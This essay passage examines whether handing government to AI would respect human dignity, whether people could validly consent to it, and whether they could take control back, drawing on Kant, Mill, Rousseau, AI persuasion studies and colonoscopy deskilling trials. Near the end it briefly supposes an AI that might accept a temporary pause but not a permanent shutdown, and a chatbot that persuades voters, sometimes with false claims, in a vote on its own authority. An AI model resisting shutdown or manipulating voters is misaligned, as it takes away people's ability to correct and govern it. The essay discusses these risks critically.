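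By this reasoning, machines could drive the price of all human labour down to ten cents an hour without reducing anyone's dignity. A Kantian could therefore let machines do all the work, but not let them run everyone's life. In 1793 Kant called a paternal government, which treats its subjects like children who can't tell what is good for them, the greatest despotism imaginable. He objected to it even if the ruler was benevolent, as defenders of freedom as non-domination later did.

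In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that servants, apprentices and others who depended on someone else for their living should not vote, and nor should any women, though he insisted that they all kept their freedom and equality as human beings. If machines did all the work, most people might depend on the state or the machines' owners, and would then not qualify to vote by Kant's standard. Few Kantians today would defend that standard, but it shows that people can declare everyone's dignity equal and still give less power to those they consider dependent.

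Kant's argument also isn't limited to humans. A machine that really governed itself by moral principles would have dignity too, so his view can't explain why people should rank above it. Stewart (2024) tries to supply a reason in *The human biological advantage over AI*, arguing that only beings with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and that only beings who feel can fully understand what their actions do to others. He concludes that people would remain better qualified to lead even if AI surpassed them at almost everything. He also asserts that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a nervous system, but he would need much more evidence to establish this. Mice feel pain too, so his argument gives them a claim that it denies to the machine, even though they don't construct ethical systems.

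### Catholic teaching on work

The Catholic Church likewise holds that people have dignity regardless of what they can do, but it gives work a larger place in a good life. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote that work is "for man" and not man "for work". He held that what work does for the worker matters more than what the worker produces, because a person becomes in a sense "more a human being" through work. He also warned that machines could become almost an enemy to people if they took away the satisfaction and responsibility of work.

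More recent Vatican documents apply this to AI. *Antiqua et nova*, a note by two Vatican departments in January 2025, says that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God, not from skills or success. It warns that AI may leave workers less skilled and under more surveillance, and repeats Pope Francis's view that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work. Francis had written in *Laudato si'* (2015) that giving money to the poor should be temporary, and that the larger aim was to let them live with dignity through work. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals within days of his election in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

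If nobody's labour were needed, then, a Catholic could say that people had kept their dignity but lost one of the main ways to live up to it. A basic income would not make up for that loss. The Church might ask governments to keep some jobs for people even at a cost, though employers would resist. Or it could rely on John Paul's very broad definition of work, which covers almost any human activity, manual or intellectual, including looking after a parent or restoring a chapel. But he also saw work as a service to others, and it is hard to serve people by doing for them what a machine would do better. A monk who copies a manuscript by hand as an act of devotion may not mind that, but a nurse probably would.

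### Respect for what people contribute

Other philosophers tie respect more closely to contribution. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Michael Sandel argues that people need recognition as producers as well as a fair share as consumers. He quotes Robert Kennedy, who said in 1968 that a decent job let a man say, "I helped to build this country." Sandel doesn't think pay measures contribution, since a casino owner may earn thousands of times as much as a schoolteacher. He thinks citizens should argue about what counts as a valuable contribution and give people the chance to make one.

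Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016), in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)*, list four things people want from a job besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Their list overlaps with Jahoda's latent benefits of work, but they treat access to these goods as a matter of justice, because jobs take up so much of people's time that those who can't get them at work have little chance of getting them anywhere else. That constraint would largely disappear if nobody had to work. People with free weekdays could find community in a choir and excellence in chess, and other members might recognise them for it, but social contribution would be the hardest to replace.

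Contribution wouldn't necessarily vanish, because someone can contribute without being indispensable. If a lifeguard pulls a child from the sea, the parents are right to thank her even though a second lifeguard was ready to jump in. But they would feel differently if she had insisted on going in ahead of a much better lifeguard. Suppose that a doctor saves 95 of every 100 patients with some illness and a machine would save 99. Her patients may be grateful to her, but four more of every 100 die than if the machine had treated them. If machines did everything better, much of what people now think of as contributing would be like this doctor's work, except where others specifically wanted a human being.

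If respect depends on contribution, as Sandel's view implies, and hardly anyone can contribute, people might reserve their respect for the few who own or direct the machines. That is an unattractive result, and the view is also harsh on people who can't contribute much now, such as someone with severe dementia. The philosopher Stephen Darwall (1977) distinguished two kinds of respect. We owe one to every person simply as a person, and give the other, which is closer to esteem, for character or accomplishments. Kant was mostly writing about the first kind and Sandel about the second. A person with severe dementia is entitled to the first kind in full, whatever they can do.

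Given Darwall's distinction, the loss is smaller, but people do want esteem, and a law can't provide it. A government can require officials to explain a decision to a nurse or let her appeal it, but it can't make her neighbours admire her for work they know a machine would have done better.

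## Can people consent to a handover, and can they undo it?

Some people would accept less esteem, and perhaps less purpose, in exchange for AI that kept their children healthy. Suppose a large majority of a country's voters chose to put an AI system in charge for good. People who value self-government usually respect what voters choose, but this choice would deprive later votes of any effect. It is unclear whether such a vote could give the AI system a right to rule, or whether people who regretted it could take control back.

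### Mill and Rousseau on giving up freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law is right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". Mill thinks society should normally leave voluntary choices alone, partly because choosing something is evidence that the chooser finds it at least bearable. But a slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence that he finds slavery bearable, as it would be for a worker who could quit a bad job. By selling himself, he also gives up all later use of the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice.

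Likewise, if people had lived for fifty years under a machine that nobody could remove, their obedience would not show that they still consented. But slavery controls a person's whole life, whereas a governing machine might let people choose their own work, religion and spouses. Mill's argument is therefore stronger against a machine that arranges everything than against one that only keeps the peace.

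Some philosophers reject Mill's argument even for slavery. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves. Several countries also let dying patients end their lives with a doctor's help, which ends all their later choices. Such laws count against Mill's claim that freedom can't include giving up all future freedom, but less against his point about evidence, since the patient doesn't go on living under someone else's power.

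Even if Nozick is right about individuals, a country includes people who never agreed. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius asked why a whole people could not give itself to a king if one man could give himself to a master. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), answered that parents can make arrangements for their children's good but can't give away their children's liberty for ever. An arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. If the voting age were 18, nobody under 68 would have voted in a referendum held fifty years earlier.

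Rousseau's other arguments are less convincing here. He says that someone without liberty has no moral responsibility for what he does, yet slaves have treated one another well or badly. He also asks what a people could get in return for its freedom, since a king lives off his subjects. A machine might instead feed everyone, which would make the bargain more tempting. But his argument about children applies however good the bargain is.

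### Promises with a way out

People bind themselves, and sometimes their children, through constitutions, treaties and marriages, but these usually offer a way out, even if it is slow and expensive. Most constitutions allow amendments, most countries allow divorce, and Britain left the European Union in 2020 under a treaty article that lets any member leave. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage. Mill largely agreed about the law, but added that people who leave still owe something to their children and to anyone who had planned a life around the promise.

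Some other choices are also irreversible, such as having a child or giving away a kidney. The donor can't get her kidney back, but she can still decide where to live and how to vote. A permanent handover would take away people's means of making later decisions together. A supporter might reply that people should bind themselves because they may choose badly later, and cite Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. But the crew untied him once the ship had passed, so his example doesn't support a permanent handover.

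It can be hard to tell in advance which commitments are permanent, and this may depend less on what a treaty says than on who has the power to allow an exit. The treaty of 1707 united Scotland with England "for ever", yet Scots voted on independence in 2014 and could have left. But the British government had to agree to that vote, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold another without Westminster's consent.

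### What valid consent would need

Consent requires information. A patient who agrees to an operation should know roughly what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. People can still consent to risks that nobody fully understands, as volunteers do in drug trials, but the volunteers can leave whenever they like. Voters who approved a permanent handover to AI would face similar uncertainty without the right to leave.

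They would also need a real alternative, though not necessarily a good one. Someone with a burst appendix has little choice but to have surgery, and her consent is still valid. Rousseau describes a robber with a pistol, whose victim also has little choice but owes him nothing for giving in. Unlike the surgeon, the robber caused the danger. If AI companies built dangerous systems and then told voters that only another AI system could protect them, their offer would be a bit like the robber's, even if the claim was true. Voters might be wise to accept, but that wouldn't show they wanted a machine to rule them.

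A vote for a handover would also bind the people who voted against it. Rousseau asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that a majority can bind a minority only if everyone has once agreed to majority voting. No real country began that way. A more practical justification for majority rule is that the losers can try again, but a permanent handover would prevent that. Objectors might get a territory of their own, but they would depend on the machine to respect its borders. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. Even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people.

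### Could a machine talk people into it?

A vote would also mean little if someone had manipulated the voters, and AI systems are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the questions and were paid to prepare. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI raised about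 21 pence more.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had trained against AI. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate. Someone could therefore come away feeling well informed and vote based on false claims.

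Hidden persuasion appears much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted support in a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, although a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never came across the argument, and those who did changed their minds only slightly. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

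The comparison favours open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, only about 3 points would be left. But a referendum is held on one day, and people couldn't reverse a permanent handover after the effect wore off. A burst of open argument in the week before the vote could therefore do more damage than months of quiet bias. Requiring two votes a year apart would help, although there would presumably be another burst before the second.

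Both experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot. Velez and colleagues note that in ordinary use, Americans asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 conversations with Claude in late September 2026. More people might ask before a vote on AI itself, when the chatbot would have an interest in the outcome. English courts are suspicious of a will if the person who drafted it inherits under it, and voters would have similar reasons to suspect the chatbot's advice. The same methods could also frighten people out of a handover that would have done them good, particularly if a rival company or a government trained the chatbot.

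### Do people lose the skill to take over?

According to Chin and colleagues, people are in control only if they can change their goals, see what is happening, decide what to do and act with enough force. Taking control back from a machine would therefore require legal power, information, skill and material leverage. Access to information might be easy to protect in simple cases. If the software that runs a city's waterworks also produces the only record of whether the water is safe, the city can hire an inspector with her own testing kit. It would be much harder to check independently how well a machine was running an economy.

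The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marked suspicious spots on the screen, but they switched it on only on certain days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

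Something other than AI may have caused the fall, though. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have rushed (nobody recorded how long they spent looking), or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. The biggest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and those rates may have drifted back towards the average. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per patient did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a contested first signal, and notes that results like this are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

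A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

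| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped entirely. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from AI, so they had little reason to become dependent on it. And three of the seven less experienced doctors did at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

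People can do worse without AI after using it for only a few minutes. In the first of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had used a chatbot on 12 fraction problems then averaged 57 per cent on three more without it, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't do the easier problems, and the chatbot could hide that weakness in those who used it. In a second experiment that corrected this flaw, the averages were 71 and 77 per cent. Chatbot users who had mostly asked for answers averaged 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints averaged 76 per cent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. But *Epistemic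 Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that experiments like these do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill.

The time scale is also far too short to answer questions about a handover. A doctor who has become less attentive might recover within weeks. After forty years of government by AI, nearly everyone who had ever run a ministry would have retired or died, and the people taking over from the AI would have to learn the job from books or from the AI itself.

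### A legal right without leverage

Rousseau thought that a people could never lose the legal right to change its government, because it cannot make a law that it has no power to repeal. But people can keep a legal right after they lose the power to use it. In 1931 the British Parliament gave up making laws for Canada unless Canada asked for them. Four years later Britain's Lord Chancellor, Lord Sankey, accepted that Parliament could repeal this promise as a matter of abstract law, but added that "that is theory and has no relation to realities". Canadians by then had their own government and no need to obey Parliament.

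People trying to enforce a right against their rulers have usually been able to withhold something. According to Roman tradition, the common people walked out of the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the nobles let them have their own officials, the tribunes. If people's work produces 60 per cent of a country's income, a month-long general strike costs 5 per cent of a year's income, so even a callous ruler has a reason to negotiate. If machines did almost everything and people's work produced 1 per cent, the same strike would cost less than 0.1 per cent, and refusing to pay taxes would achieve just as little. The strikers would also have more to lose than the Romans did, since they would depend on the machines for food.

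People might need leverage over a machine even if it was designed to give back control when they asked. They would be most likely to ask if the machine had proved faulty, and the fault might be in the part that was meant to give back control. They could try to keep some leverage, for example by having human crews run the power stations that supplied the data centres. But a general who seized the power stations could then threaten to cut off the electricity unless the country met his demands.

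### Testing whether people could take control back

The simplest way for a society to test whether it has only delegated decisions to machines is to set an expiry date, after which a machine's authority ends unless people vote to renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults who had accepted it would be dead by then. James Madison replied that the uncertainty would unsettle property rights and discourage hard work. Such uncertainty would probably cost more than the votes themselves. Britain's 2016 referendum cost about £130 million, or less than £3 per registered voter.

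An expiry date on a handover works only if the people who vote on renewal are still independent. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws for four years. When the act was due to expire, the Nazis were the only party left in parliament, and they renewed it. If voters had come to rely on an AI for their news and their income, they might renew its authority just as automatically.

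Regular practice without AI would help preserve skill, and The Decoder reports that experts want doctors to practise this way. But doctors would miss more adenomas while working without AI. Across 20 trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital had 10,000 colonoscopy patients a year and examined one in ten without AI, its doctors would miss adenomas in about 81 patients whom AI would have helped. Suppose this practice prevented a six-point fall in unaided detection, like the one in Poland. The practice would then make up for those 81 patients only if the software was unavailable for about 1,350 patients a year.

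The real number of missed patients may be smaller, about 29, because detection rates with and without AI in Poland differed by only 2.9 points. But it is unclear how much practice would help. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If detection fell because they lost skill, that much practice did not prevent it. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, which put no passengers at risk, but somebody has to pay for the simulators and the pilots' time.

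A tougher test is a trial withdrawal, in which people switch the system off for a while and see whether they can manage, as Pedersen and colleagues did with colonoscopy. The less experienced doctors in their study found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients with AI and 36.3 per cent after losing it. If losing AI caused the whole difference, it led them to miss polyps in about 15 of the 476 patients they saw in the last phase. If AI had raised a whole country's output by 20 per cent, two weeks without it would cost about 0.8 per cent of annual output before AI, provided everyone could go straight back to the old ways of working. If they couldn't, the cost would be much higher, and some hospital patients would probably die.

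A government could limit the harm from a test withdrawal by starting with one town or ministry. But if it announced the withdrawal in advance, people would look more capable than they were, because retired staff could come back for a fortnight. The test would also be weak evidence of whether the AI would accept a permanent shutdown, since it might accept a pause that it expected to end. And each year's test would do more harm than the last if people were becoming more dependent. If ministers ever cancelled the test because too many people would die, they would know they could no longer take back control.
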